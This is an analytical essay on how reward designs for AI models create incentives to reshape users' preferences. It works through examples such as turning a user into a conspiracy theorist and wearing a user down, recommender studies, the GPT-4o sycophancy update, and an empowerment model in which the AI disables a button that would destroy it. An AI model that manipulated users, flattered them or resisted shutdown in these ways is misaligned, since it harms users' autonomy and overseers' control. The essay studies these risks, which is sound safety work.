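At ten steps, influencing Bob scores higher than leaving him alone once λ exceeds about 1.57. When λ is 1, leaving him alone scores 200 and influencing him scores −200. When λ is 2, leaving him alone scores 300 and influencing him scores 600.

The threshold falls as the horizon gets longer, to 1.25 at a hundred steps, but it never goes below 1.22. The initial-reward score counts natural Bob's objection at every step, so the objection's total grows with the horizon, while the real-time score counts it only once. Carroll and colleagues analyze the real-time score in simple settings with two preference states, no chance events and a change that cannot be undone. They prove that influence is optimal over a long enough horizon if the person's average rating after the change can be higher than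 any policy could achieve without it, because changing the person lowers the score only once and the gain recurs. Bob's change can be undone, so the theorem does not strictly cover him, but the arithmetic is similar.

Even when λ is below the threshold, Bob's beliefs still affect the AI's reward. If he became a conspiracy theorist for some other reason and the AI went on leaving him alone, he would rate that at −100, and any positive λ would subtract part of that loss from the AI's reward. The AI therefore earns more reward by keeping Bob as he is when λ is small and positive, but by converting him when λ is large.

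The AI could also give people wants that take no effort to satisfy, rather than making anyone as passionate as Bob. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, argues that such desires are a problem for theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants, since those theories need some principle for adding up satisfied desires. A designer who adds the real-time score to an AI's objective has chosen a simple sum as that principle.

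Learning algorithms can discover this kind of strategy on their own. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard Q-learning program learned to make recommendations that shifted the content preferences of simulated users. The simulation was much smaller than a real platform, but it was designed to reproduce a known cause of opinion shifts among social media users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues warn of the same incentive in recommenders trained over long horizons in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022).

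### One weight for every case

With the ratings so far, a designer could set λ to 0.8, and the AI would spare Derek the poet's life and leave Bob alone. But suppose influenced Bob believes more fervently and rates conspiracy theories at 1,000. The AI then scores higher by converting him once λ exceeds 110H / (990H − 1,100), which is 0.125 at ten steps and about 0.11 in the long run. Any λ large enough to protect Derek would therefore also lead the AI to convert Bob.

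The conflict also arises with less extreme ratings. The person in the earlier example who always prefers inaction rates it 5 points above influence, and being influenced raises both ratings by 20. Each act of influence therefore lowers the AI's reward by 5 points under the starting preferences and 5λ under the present ones, and raises it by 20λ at the next step. The AI gains overall when λ is above one third.

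| Case | What the AI does when λ is above the threshold | Threshold over a long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, if his influenced self rates conspiracy theories at 1,000 | Converts him | 0.11 |
| Clickbait | Shows news until the last item | 0.25 |
| Both selves prefer inaction | Influences the person anyway | 0.33 |
| Derek | Leaves him out of poetry | 0.50 |
| Bob, with his original ratings | Converts him | 1.22 |

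In general, the AI avoids a policy that gives the starting self g points a step and takes d points a step from the later self when λ is above g/d. But when λ is above L/G, the AI gains in the long run from a conversion that takes L points a step from the starting self and yields ratings G points higher than the person would otherwise have given. A single λ can prevent all such policies and conversions only if every g/d is smaller than every L/G, and nothing about people guarantees that.

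Limiting the rating scale would not guarantee it either. Suppose ratings run from −10 to 10, and someone who mildly dislikes gambling promotions rates them −1 and their absence 1. If the AI can turn this person into a keen gambler who rates promotions at 10, L is 2 and G is 9, so the threshold above which the AI scores higher by converting them is about 0.22. Derek's threshold is still 0.5.

Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that meets one of two people at random: Diana, a tired woman on the couch whom it could get to exercise, or Bob, whom it could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Their ratings are identical, so even if the system knows them, any weighting that leads it to nudge Diana also leads it to convert Bob. If nudging Diana is right and converting Bob is wrong, any general rule based on the ratings alone must get one of the two cases wrong.

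An AI that can tell its users apart also makes the trade-off separately for each one. With a weight that is safe for the average user, the AI may still gain from converting the most suggestible users. The models Williams and Carroll trained similarly singled out the vulnerable 2%.

A short horizon can keep a high weight safe in some cases but not in others. If the AI plans only two steps ahead, no positive λ makes converting Bob worthwhile. But an AI that plans one step ahead will show clickbait whatever the weight, because the disillusionment that follows falls outside its horizon. Designers may also misjudge the horizon. A recommender that picks each video by its predicted effect on the length of the whole viewing session appears to plan one choice at a time. Carroll and colleagues argue that if its designers keep retraining it on data from its own recommendations, and its predictions are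 accurate enough, it will converge on the policy that is best over the full session.

Choosing weights has already gone wrong in a commercial product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting flattery.

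Small-scale tests with users had also gone well, but they relied partly on the same thumbs ratings, so they were a poor check on a model that had learned to please. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The episode shows how hard it can be to predict what an extra term will do to the balance of the reward, although the primary signal was not anybody's starting preferences and the episode does not show that users came to want anything new.

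### In defence of the real-time score

Someone might reply that converting Bob is right. A moment goes well or badly for the person living through it, so that person's rating should decide. If the numbers are accurate, Bob has one terrible step and then enjoys every step after it. The defender could add that anyone who recoils from this does not really believe the numbers.

The defence is convincing for Alice if she becomes relaxed on her own. It is harder to accept for Bob, because the AI produced the self whose ratings justify what it did. *Constructive Alignment* describes the general problem: the fact that a system satisfies people's expressed preferences doesn't show whether it respects their agency or gets compliance by shaping their wants. Carroll and colleagues add that the defence needs two contested assumptions, that a person's good is a sum over moments and that ratings by different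 selves share a scale. Reward-learning methods would also have to measure the ratings accurately enough for the sum to be meaningful.

A defender of the real-time score can also object to the ratings in the example. If conversion were so bad for natural Bob, he would have given it a rating low enough to prevent it. Over ten steps, leaving him alone earns 100 by the real-time score, and the nine steps after conversion earn 900, so he would have to rate the first exposure below −800 to prevent conversion. Over a hundred steps, he would have to rate it below −8,900.

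Carroll and colleagues answer that this turns rating into strategic voting. Natural Bob would choose whatever number defeats influenced Bob instead of reporting how bad the exposure is, and influenced Bob could do the same. If natural Bob lowers his rating to −8,000, influenced Bob can win again by raising his own from 100 to just over 900, since his rating counts nine times. Natural Bob can then go lower still, and this can continue without end.

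This reply assumes that the ratings have no limits. Suppose they must lie between −100 and 100, and each self votes as strategically as it can. Natural Bob then rates being left alone at 100, for a total of 100H, while conversion can earn at most 100H − 200, so he wins at every horizon. But he would win just as easily if he hardly minded conspiracy theories, because strategic ratings no longer show how strongly anyone feels. Tired Diana could use the same votes to stay on the couch, so strategic ratings protect the starting self whether or not the change would be good.

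The mixed score makes it easier for natural Bob to block the conversion, because his objection counts at all ten steps. With λ at 2, he only needs to rate exposure below −125. Influenced Bob can still outweigh this objection by giving higher ratings, so the designer has to rely on honest ratings and then choose λ on some other basis.

Honest ratings can also cause a problem, because the mixed score may count later happiness twice. Natural Bob may have given exposure −100 after considering that he would be a happy conspiracy theorist and deciding that this was no consolation. The mixed score would then add that happiness again, at a weight he never agreed to. Carroll and colleagues raise this doubt about Pettigrew's weighted average of selves, since a person's present utilities might already include their view of how much a later self should matter. They also point out that if people reassess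 the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights could lead to inconsistent plans. A fixed λ avoids this inconsistency, but it means the designer decides for the person how much their later selves count.

### Penalising frustration only

The AI gains from converting Bob because the mixed score gives credit for his later enthusiasm. A designer could remove that credit and keep the penalty for frustration:

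U_pen = U_IR − μ Σ max(0, −R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)).

Here μ is the weight on frustration, and a rating of zero means the person is indifferent to the step. Ratings below zero lower the score given by the starting preferences, and ratings above zero don't change it.

The philosopher Christoph Fehige has defended a similar asymmetry for judging how good a world is. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is no better and no worse than having no preference at all. He calls this view antifrustrationism. If it is right, an AI does no good by creating a want just to satisfy it.

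The one-sided penalty handles the cases where the mixed score failed. Over ten steps, converting Bob now scores −1,000 − 100μ, since natural Bob hates the first exposure, and leaving him alone scores 100. No weight makes conversion worthwhile, even if influenced Bob rates conspiracy theories at 1,000. The AI also leaves alone the person who always prefers inaction. Derek's life as a poet adds 5 − 10μ a step, so the AI won't make him a poet if μ is above 0.5. More generally, the starting self can lose at most μ times the frustration that the AI's choice removes, and Bob has no frustration if the AI leaves him alone.

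But an AI can remove frustration by lowering a person's demands. Suppose Alice has become relaxed by herself after week five and rates each refusal of fast food at −5. In week six, the assistant could wear her down until she no longer expects to get what she asks for. She would still dislike that week's refusal, but afterwards she would be resigned and rate refusals at 0. Health-minded Alice rates a week of this persuasion at 4, slightly below the 5 she gives an ordinary refusal, and gives ordering the food −5 as before. The totals for weeks six to ten are:

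| What the assistant does | Initial-reward score | Frustration | Score with μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes on refusing | 25 | 25 | −50 |
| Orders the food | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| Wears her down, then refuses | 24 | 5 | 9 |

If the assistant could not wear her down, the penalty would work as intended, and with μ at 3 the assistant would order the food. When it can, wearing her down scores best for any μ between 0.05 and 9.8. Above 9.8, the penalty for the one week of frustration during the persuasion is too large for that strategy to score best. Raising μ does not reliably prevent the problem, though, because over a year of weekly requests the upper limit rises to about 104.

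The mixed score does better here. Relaxed Alice rates fast food at 10, and the assistant gets credit for that under the mixed score, so ordering the food beats wearing her down once λ is above about 0.89. The credit for satisfaction that rewards the assistant for creating enthusiasts also rewards it for giving someone what they want instead of talking them out of it. Under the one-sided penalty, a satisfied Alice and a resigned Alice count the same. Fehige's principle, applied to one person's changing wants, has the same implication. If having no preference is as good as having a satisfied one, getting rid of a frustrated preference does as much good as satisfying it.

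The penalty also discourages an AI from raising people's standards. An AI music tutor that teaches a pupil to hear the faults in her own playing may frustrate her for months before she can correct them. The tutor loses reward for those months, and it gains reward for her later delight only to the extent that she valued it at the start.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes a limit in place of a penalty. Its "reflective endorsement" constraint rules out policies under which the person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by their final preferences, would exceed a set tolerance. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would then prefer some readily available alternative. No gain to the starting self can justify exceeding the limit, so it would rule out Derek's career if he still hated poetry at the end. But an AI could meet the limit by changing the final self. Influenced Bob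 would endorse everything that made him a conspiracy theorist, and the assistant could refuse Alice for weeks and wear her down just before the end. *Constructive Alignment* therefore combines this limit with others, including bounds on how far a system may shift a person's preferences or beliefs.

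## Penalising change in preferences or loss of options

An assistant that wears Alice down stops her minding its refusals by changing her. A designer could charge the AI for the change itself. The score then has the general form

U = U_task − λ Σ d(θₜ, θₜ*).

U_task is the score for the task, for example the initial-reward score. θₜ is the person's preference state at step t under the AI's policy, and θₜ* is the state a chosen baseline assigns to that step. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and λ sets the penalty for each unit of distance.

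A penalty of this kind doesn't require comparing one self's ratings with another's. Suppose again that each step of a poet's life is worth 5 points to the starting Derek, and count his aversion to poetry as one unit of distance per step. Over ten steps or more, a λ of 6 keeps the AI from pushing him into that life, however the later Derek would rate it. But the same penalty would also stop the AI if Derek changed just as much and loved the result.

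### Choosing the baseline

The example of the therapy client who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought shows how much the choice of baseline, θₜ*, matters. Suppose he would drop these patterns on his own in week six of ten. A chatbot could help him drop them by week two, or it could encourage them every week, so that he would drop them only once the encouragement stopped. The table counts the weeks in which his attitude differs from each baseline.

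| What the chatbot does | Baseline: his starting preferences | Baseline: his natural path | Baseline: the chatbot does nothing that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourages the old patterns | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Helps him drop them by week two | 9 | 4 | 1 |

If the baseline is his starting preferences, the chatbot avoids the whole penalty by blocking his recovery. Researchers found the same problem when they penalised robots for side effects on objects. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent whose baseline is the starting state stops a moving pallet that it should have left alone.

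A penalty for departing from the natural path allows the client to recover, but it is almost as large for helping him as for holding him back. This makes it unsuitable for teaching and therapy, where the purpose is often to change people. Carroll and colleagues object in their 2024 paper that a designer who relies on the natural path gives up on the AI helping anyone do better than they would have done alone.

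This baseline can also give an AI a reason to undo its own good work. In one of the 2019 experiments, agents earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it broke. Some agents with an inaction baseline then put the vase back so that it broke, because every step with an intact vase would have added to the penalty. A chatbot might similarly help the client through a job interview in week three and then restore his old habits of thought until week six, cutting its penalty from 4 to 2.

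*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) avoids this by comparing each step with what would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step. In the last column of the table, the penalty for help is small because the chatbot incurs it only once, but the same is true of any manipulation whose effects last. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that opens a door on its way to the shops, after which the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to go back. They recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode, which restores the agent's incentive to undo what it has done.

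### The 2022 recommender study

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues turned the idea into a working recommender system, though only for simulated users. At each step, the system offers a mix of items and the user picks one. The vectors uₜ and xₜ represent the user's preferences and the item, and their product uₜᵀxₜ is the item's value to the user.

A real platform cannot observe uₜ, only what it showed people and what they picked. The researchers therefore assume that users are more likely to pick an item the more they value it. They then train a neural network on past interactions to predict a probability distribution over a user's next preferences from that user's history. The assumed choice rule converts this distribution into a prediction of the next pick, which can be compared with the real one. To forecast the effects of a new recommender, they let it choose the next items, sample a pick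 from the network's prediction, add both to the history and repeat.

The penalty also requires an estimate of how the same user's preferences would have developed with a different recommender. One network infers the user's starting preferences from their later behaviour, and another predicts how those preferences would have changed under the other recommender. Considering only future changes in preferences would miss part of the harm, because earlier recommendations may already have pushed current users to extremes.

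Carroll and colleagues call a course of preferences a "safe shift" if designers trust it enough to measure others against it. They offer two candidates. In the first, preferences stay at u₀. They consider this very crude and don't want a system that tries to keep people the same. The second is the natural path, which would ideally be how a user's tastes would develop if they could see and take in all the content there is. Since nobody can, the researchers instead use a recommender that shows a random selection.

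They define the distance from a safe shift as

D = Σ E[uₜᵀxₜ − (uₜ^safe)ᵀxₜ],

where xₜ is what the user picks under the recommender they are testing. D is large if users like their picks much more than they would have liked the same items with the safe preferences. If a designer subtracts ν times D from ordinary engagement, each step contributes

(1 − ν) uₜᵀxₜ + ν (uₜ^safe)ᵀxₜ.

This penalty in effect bases part of the rating on the preferences of another version of the user. The experiments give equal weight to the user's present, starting and natural-path preferences.

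With a single safe shift, raising ν above 1 has the odd effect of making the weight on present preferences negative, so the AI would gain when users dislike what they pick. The distance D also depends only on the items picked. If someone sees only gardening posts and loses a love of music, D stays at zero as long as they like gardening as much as before. And because present ratings still count for a third of the average, they can outweigh the other two versions' ratings if influence makes them high enough. If influenced Bob rates conspiracy theories at 1,000, converting him over ten steps gets an average of 2,300 points from the three versions, against 100 for leaving him alone.

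The simulated users' tastes lie on a circle. Users in two regions of the circle choose more predictably, which makes them easier to keep engaged. Most users drift toward one of these regions when recommendations are random, but a recommender trained for long-term engagement drives them to the other. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users when the researchers could use the true rules of user behaviour. A myopic system considers only the next pick.

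| Recommender | Rated by present preferences | Rated by starting preferences | Rated by natural-path preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term system gets the most engagement, but users' starting selves would have found its picks worthless on average. With the penalty, users stay much closer to both safe shifts. Carroll and colleagues say the penalty lowers engagement slightly, but the fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which a commercial platform would not consider slight. The last column is weak evidence that users are better off, because it adds up the same three ratings that the penalised systems trained on.

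The last row also shows that users of the penalised long-term system like their picks less (5.28) than they would have with their starting preferences (6.21). Their tastes have changed, and the recommendations have not fully adjusted to match.

In practice, designers would have to train and test the recommender on the learned model of users. When the researchers did this, the penalised system still scored much higher, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the harmful system. The model's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17, which ranked the systems correctly, but its estimate for the harmful system was more than twice the true sum.

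Carroll and colleagues call the work a first step and say they chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. Real people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, and the simulated users have no such beliefs. These users tend to adopt preferences that suit what they expect to see, so the study doesn't test what the penalty would do for someone like Derek, who changes and is miserable.

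### What later work adds

Later research has taken up parts of the proposal. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), a mathematical study, cites it as an example of learning from data how preferences change, whereas other researchers borrow ready-made models from psychology or the study of opinion. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender on a learned simulation of users. When the researchers changed five-star ratings in a user's history to one star, the simulated engagement changed accordingly. They call the simulator a useful stand-in for reward and "not an oracle". They use it to train the recommender to increase engagement, so the paper is relevant to the proposal's forecasting but not to its penalty.

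Real data on preference change are harder to interpret. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) uses Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to track how difficult it is for users to change their preferences. Rystrøm warns that the sample is biased and that the measure may not capture what it is meant to.

A field experiment on the social network X gives better evidence and complicates the choice of baseline. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on their views, according to Nature Asia. A designer who measured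 the algorithm's influence by turning it off would have found almost none, because those users had already changed. This supports the 2022 study's attempt to reconstruct where users started. It also counts against a baseline in which the system does nothing from the current step onward, because that baseline treats the effects of past influence as normal.

None of this work tests the penalty on real people.

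### Forbidding influence altogether

A designer who doesn't trust any value of λ could make the natural path compulsory. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues call this constrained real-time reward. The AI maximises the real-time score U_RT, but it may choose only among policies for which

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

The AI's policy must leave every possible course of the person's preferences exactly as likely as if the AI did nothing. The AI then cannot raise its score by making the person easier to please, so the designer can score each step by the preferences the person has at that step.

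This constraint works well for Alice when refusing or ordering food has no effect on what she wants. If she relaxes by herself, the assistant starts ordering what she asks for. If she would relax only when soothed, the constraint prevents the assistant from soothing her.

Most of the paper's examples offer the AI few actions, and nearly all of those actions change the person. The AI therefore does nothing for Bob, Derek, Diana on her couch and Charlie with his glass of water. In the clickbait example it shows ordinary news, which the paper counts as inaction. Doing nothing is a good result for Bob and a debatable one for Diana. Because the examples include so few actions, they exaggerate how often a real assistant would have to do nothing. But almost anything an assistant says to a real person makes some difference to what they later want, so an assistant that followed the equation literally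 could hardly speak. Designers could allow small deviations, but deciding how small is as hard as choosing λ.

The constraint also has a loophole, because it compares only probabilities. If Alice has an even chance of relaxing, depending on whether a friend moves in, the assistant may still switch which case leads her to relax, for example so that she relaxes in whichever case fast food is easier to get.

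### People who change without the AI

The initial-reward score leaves out both what the person's preferences become and whether anyone satisfies those later preferences. A penalty for leaving the natural path addresses only the first omission.

When Alice relaxes by herself, she is on her natural path, so the distance is zero whether the assistant refuses her or orders her food. Subtracting λ times zero from both scores changes nothing, however large λ is, so her starting preferences still favour refusing. Krakovna and colleagues explain why a penalty on side effects works this way. Doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but the agent does not cause them, so "they don't count as side effects". That is reasonable if the aim is to limit the damage an agent does, but too lenient for an assistant that someone relies on for their meals.

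The penalty can even apply when the assistant helps. Suppose Alice would relax a little if left alone, and much more if somebody started bringing her the food she asked for. Ordering it would then change her preferences in a way that leaving her alone would not, so the assistant would be penalised for every pizza that made her fonder of pizza.

Combining penalties can cover both omissions. With a weight of μ = 3 on frustration, wearing Alice down scored 9 for weeks six to ten, ordering the food scored −25, and continuing to refuse scored −50. A second penalty subtracts λ for each week she is off her natural path. Wearing her down makes her resigned for weeks seven to ten, so it now scores 9 − 4λ, and ordering the food is best once λ is above 8.5. A λ of 10 is enough over any number of weeks, because the penalty applies every week she stays resigned.

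With the same λ, the music tutor would lose 10 points for every week in which the pupil's standards were higher than they would have been without lessons, on top of the penalty for her frustration.

### Keeping options open

Rather than guess what later selves will want, a designer could try to preserve their ability to get it. Attainable utility preservation is a penalty of this type. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets it out, the designer adds some auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N to the main one, R, and scores each action by

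R(s, a) − λ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / SCALE(s).

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could get under Rᵢ after taking action a, a₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing, and SCALE normalises the penalty. An action gets a large penalty if it greatly changes how well the agent could pursue other aims.

The auxiliary aims don't have to resemble anything a person wants. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that preserving the agent's ability to earn a single randomly generated reward was enough to avoid many side effects. This is attractive if nobody can predict what the person will want later, since a robot that keeps things intact for one arbitrary purpose will tend to leave them intact for others. However, the formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which can discourage welcome changes.

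Krakovna and colleagues derive a similar term from the idea that someone may set the agent another task later. At each step, the agent gets an extra reward in proportion to

Σ F(i) E[γ^{Nᵢ(s)}],

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal i, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps it would take from the present state, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Goals that the agent could reach quickly add more, and impossible ones add nothing.

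The researchers tested the term in small grid worlds. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a person who will eat it. Once the person eats the sushi, any future task that involves it becomes impossible, so the agent took it off the belt in every episode. The researchers then ran a baseline policy that did nothing alongside the agent, and gave the agent full credit for any future task it could complete as quickly as the baseline could. This stopped the interference. When a neural network approximated the term, interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. The researchers prove that the correction removes the incentive to interfere when outcomes are certain, but leave uncertain outcomes for future work.

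The sushi example matters for later selves because satisfying a want often uses up an option. A retired person who spends her savings on a long trip can do less afterwards, so an AI that simply valued open options would have a reason to stop her. An AI that measured losses against the baseline would not, because she would have spent the money anyway. It would still have a reason to avoid losing her savings through its own actions, whatever she later wanted them for.

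These terms measure what the agent could do, though, and an assistant can keep its own options open while the person loses theirs. An AI managing Alice's money could keep every investment open to itself while preventing her from withdrawing anything.

### Measuring what people can do

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose to score an AI by people's own power to reach their goals. They consider a wide range of possible goals and make no attempt to find out which of them a person has. For each goal g, C_g is the probability that the person would reach it if they pursued it, reduced for delay. One person's power, in bits, is

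I = log₂ Σ C_g²,

summed over the possible goals. Someone who can reach any of k goals for certain and without delay has log₂ k bits. Squaring means that a few reliable options count for more than many doubtful ones. The full objective also adds up power over time and across people, with extra weight on those who have least.

Ignoring delay, suppose Alice has two possible goals for dinner, a healthy meal and fast food. If the assistant orders whatever she asks for, she can have either and has one bit of power. If it refuses to order fast food and she can't get it elsewhere, she has none. The assistant therefore has a reason to order what she asks for in week seven, and it doesn't need to rate her new tastes or know that they are new. But when Alice was health-minded, she asked it to refuse her fast food, and doing so would reduce her power in every later week.

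Heitzig and Potham's analysis suggests that such an AI would avoid overwhelming people with choices and would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. It would usually let people pause it, but for most settings of their model it would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. A person who later came to dislike the assistant could interrupt it but not get rid of it. These results come from small theoretical models and have not yet been tested.

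*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related idea to language models. The assistant completes only text that another model can easily predict, such as routine code, and leaves the design decisions to the person. It doesn't try to infer the person's goal. It is trained on a fixed set of human writing, so it can't make anyone more predictable during training.

A measure of power can also completely miss changes in the person. Bob the conspiracy theorist can still do everything he could do before, so a penalty on lost options would not protect him, whereas a penalty on preference change would. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of people's conversations with AI assistants, counts people as disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values, and points out that all this can happen without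 any loss of their underlying capacities.

A person's power can also stay the same while the options that make it up change. Krakovna and colleagues criticise an older measure of empowerment for staying the same when one reachable state replaces another. Heitzig and Potham's formula has the same feature, since it depends only on how many goals a person can reach and how reliably. If an AI made it impossible for Derek to return to his old job but opened up an equally reachable career in insurance, his power would be the same, though he might mind the change a great deal.

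### Whether option terms reward steering

As long as every possible goal counts equally, an AI gains nothing directly by making someone want what is easy to get. Heitzig and Potham suggest a variant in which the AI learns what people probably want and weights the goals accordingly. This would make it a better assistant, but its score would again depend on what the person wants.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a piano pupil could certainly spend her evenings watching films (C = 1) but has a poor chance of ever playing a concerto (C = 0.3). The AI is 90% sure that she wants to play the concerto. It can teach her, which raises C for the concerto to 0.6, or talk her into preferring films, after which it is 90% sure that she wants to watch films.

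| What the AI does | Power with all goals counted equally | Power with goals weighted by what she probably wants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 bits | −2.47 bits |
| Teaches her | 0.44 bits | −1.24 bits |
| Talks her into preferring films | 0.12 bits | −0.14 bits |

The AI teaches her if the weights are equal, but if they follow her wants, it scores much higher by lowering her ambitions, as it would under the real-time score.

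Even the version with equal weights leaves the AI some room to steer people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if this helped everyone reach their goals. They suggest an extra term that penalises the gap between what people believe and what the AI's own model predicts. Beliefs are also part of θ, so this is another penalty on the person's state of mind, with accuracy as its baseline. The formula also rewards anything that makes people pursue their goals more reliably. Making an impulsive person methodical would count as a gain in power, whether or not they wanted to change.

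An AI that can predict a person's choices may also favour preferences that keep other options open. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to sell her flat and put everything into a farm, which she could not undo. If the AI is scored on what she will be able to do in ten years, it scores higher by persuading her that she would rather rent. A baseline that filters out the options she would have given up anyway removes this incentive when the outcome is certain. If she is still undecided, what she would have done anyway is only a probability, and the proof no longer applies.

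## Scoring by the self who would have existed, or by every possible self

An AI scored by a person's current preferences can gain by changing them, because the changed person then does the scoring. Scoring it by the starting preferences prevents this, but those preferences are still used long after the person's own have changed. Carroll and colleagues consider two other judges that the AI can't choose: the person as they would have been without the AI, and all the selves the person could become, judging together.

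### The self who would have existed

The natural-shifts score rates each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time under the inaction policy:

U_NS = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The inner sum averages the ratings under different preference states, weighted by how likely each state would be at step t if the AI did nothing. These weights don't depend on the AI's actual policy, so the AI cannot raise its score by making the person easier to please. The weights can still change over time, which avoids relying on a single snapshot of preferences that, *Constructive Alignment* warns, may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments.

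This works well in both versions of Alice's story. If she relaxes on her own after week five, relaxed Alice rates the later weeks, as under the real-time score, so the assistant starts ordering fast food in week six. If she would relax only when soothed, health-minded Alice rates all ten weeks, as under the initial-reward score, so the assistant gains nothing by soothing her.

Derek, the would-be poet, is no better off. If the AI did nothing, he would stay ambitious, so the AI scores every step by ambitious Derek's ratings and pushes him into poetry. Once he is living as a poet, he is no longer ambitious and hates his life, but his new ratings don't count because he wouldn't have them without the AI's push.

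Scoring by the self who would have existed can also harm someone who has turned out well. Suppose a man dislikes betting promotions but would take up gambling in month three if left alone. His assistant blocks the promotions for two months, as he wants, and he never starts. From month three, the score uses the preferences of the gambler he would have been, so the assistant scores highest by sending him betting offers, even though he still dislikes them.

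Chance causes a similar problem. Suppose Alice has an even chance of relaxing by week six, depending on whether a friend moves in. From then on, the formula gives each possible Alice half the weight, whether or not the friend moved in. With the earlier ratings, ordering fast food averages 2.5 points a week and refusing averages 0. The assistant therefore orders fast food even if the friend didn't move in and Alice is as health-minded as ever.

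Carroll and colleagues list the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues as a similar approach, but these differ from the natural-shifts score in two important ways. Path-specific objectives are based on how the person would have developed in the same circumstances, so they would distinguish the Alice whose friend came from the Alice whose friend didn't. They also use the hypothetical preferences to predict what the person will do, whereas the natural-shifts score uses them only for the ratings. Under the natural-shifts score, an AI can therefore still gain by changing how someone behaves. For example, Charlie would keep his target of two units of water if left alone, but an AI scored by that target still does better by raising it to three, because he then drinks two.

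The results can be worse if the AI replans at every step and recalculates the natural path from the person's current state. Suppose Bob has become a conspiracy theorist. If the AI did nothing, his natural views would return at the next step, so influenced Bob judges only the first step of any plan. He rates conspiracy material at 100 and its absence at −100, so the best plan is to show him the material once more and then stop. But at the next step he is still a conspiracy theorist, so the AI makes the same plan again and never stops. Replanning doesn't help Derek either, because he would regain his ambition if left alone, and so an AI that plans at least two steps ahead keeps encouraging him even when he is unhappy.

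Designers also have to estimate the ratings of someone they cannot observe. The 2022 recommender study by Carroll and colleagues included an unpenalised long-term system trained in simulation. The study's learned model of users estimated that natural-path preferences would give this system's picks a total of 1.48, indicating mild approval. The true total was −1.83, which means users with those preferences would have disliked the picks.

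### A policy that every possible self accepts

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule of their own, ParetoUD, that consults every preference state the person could reach. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". Each preference state θ rates everything that happens under a policy π, including steps at which the person has other preferences:

EU_θ(π) = E_π[Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], summed over all H steps.

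A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

Every possible self must rate the policy at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Inaction always passes this test. The AI must then choose a Pareto-efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is rated at least as highly by every self and more highly by at least one. Without this second requirement, the AI could do nothing even when every self would prefer its help.

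The rule resembles a test for nudges, interventions meant to steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off by their own judgment afterwards. Pettigrew objected that manipulation can produce this later approval, and proposed that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends his test to every reachable self and to long sequences of actions.

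Consulting every reachable self prevents the AI from choosing its judges. Under Pettigrew's test, one judge is the self that the nudge creates, so an AI could look for a nudge that creates someone easy to please, although the earlier self could still object. Under ParetoUD, the panel depends on what the AI could do and stays the same whatever it does. Influenced Bob is on the panel even if nobody ever shows Bob a conspiracy theory. Converting Bob makes Influenced Bob actual, but it doesn't add a judge or give any judge more weight, so the AI gains nothing from the conversion itself.

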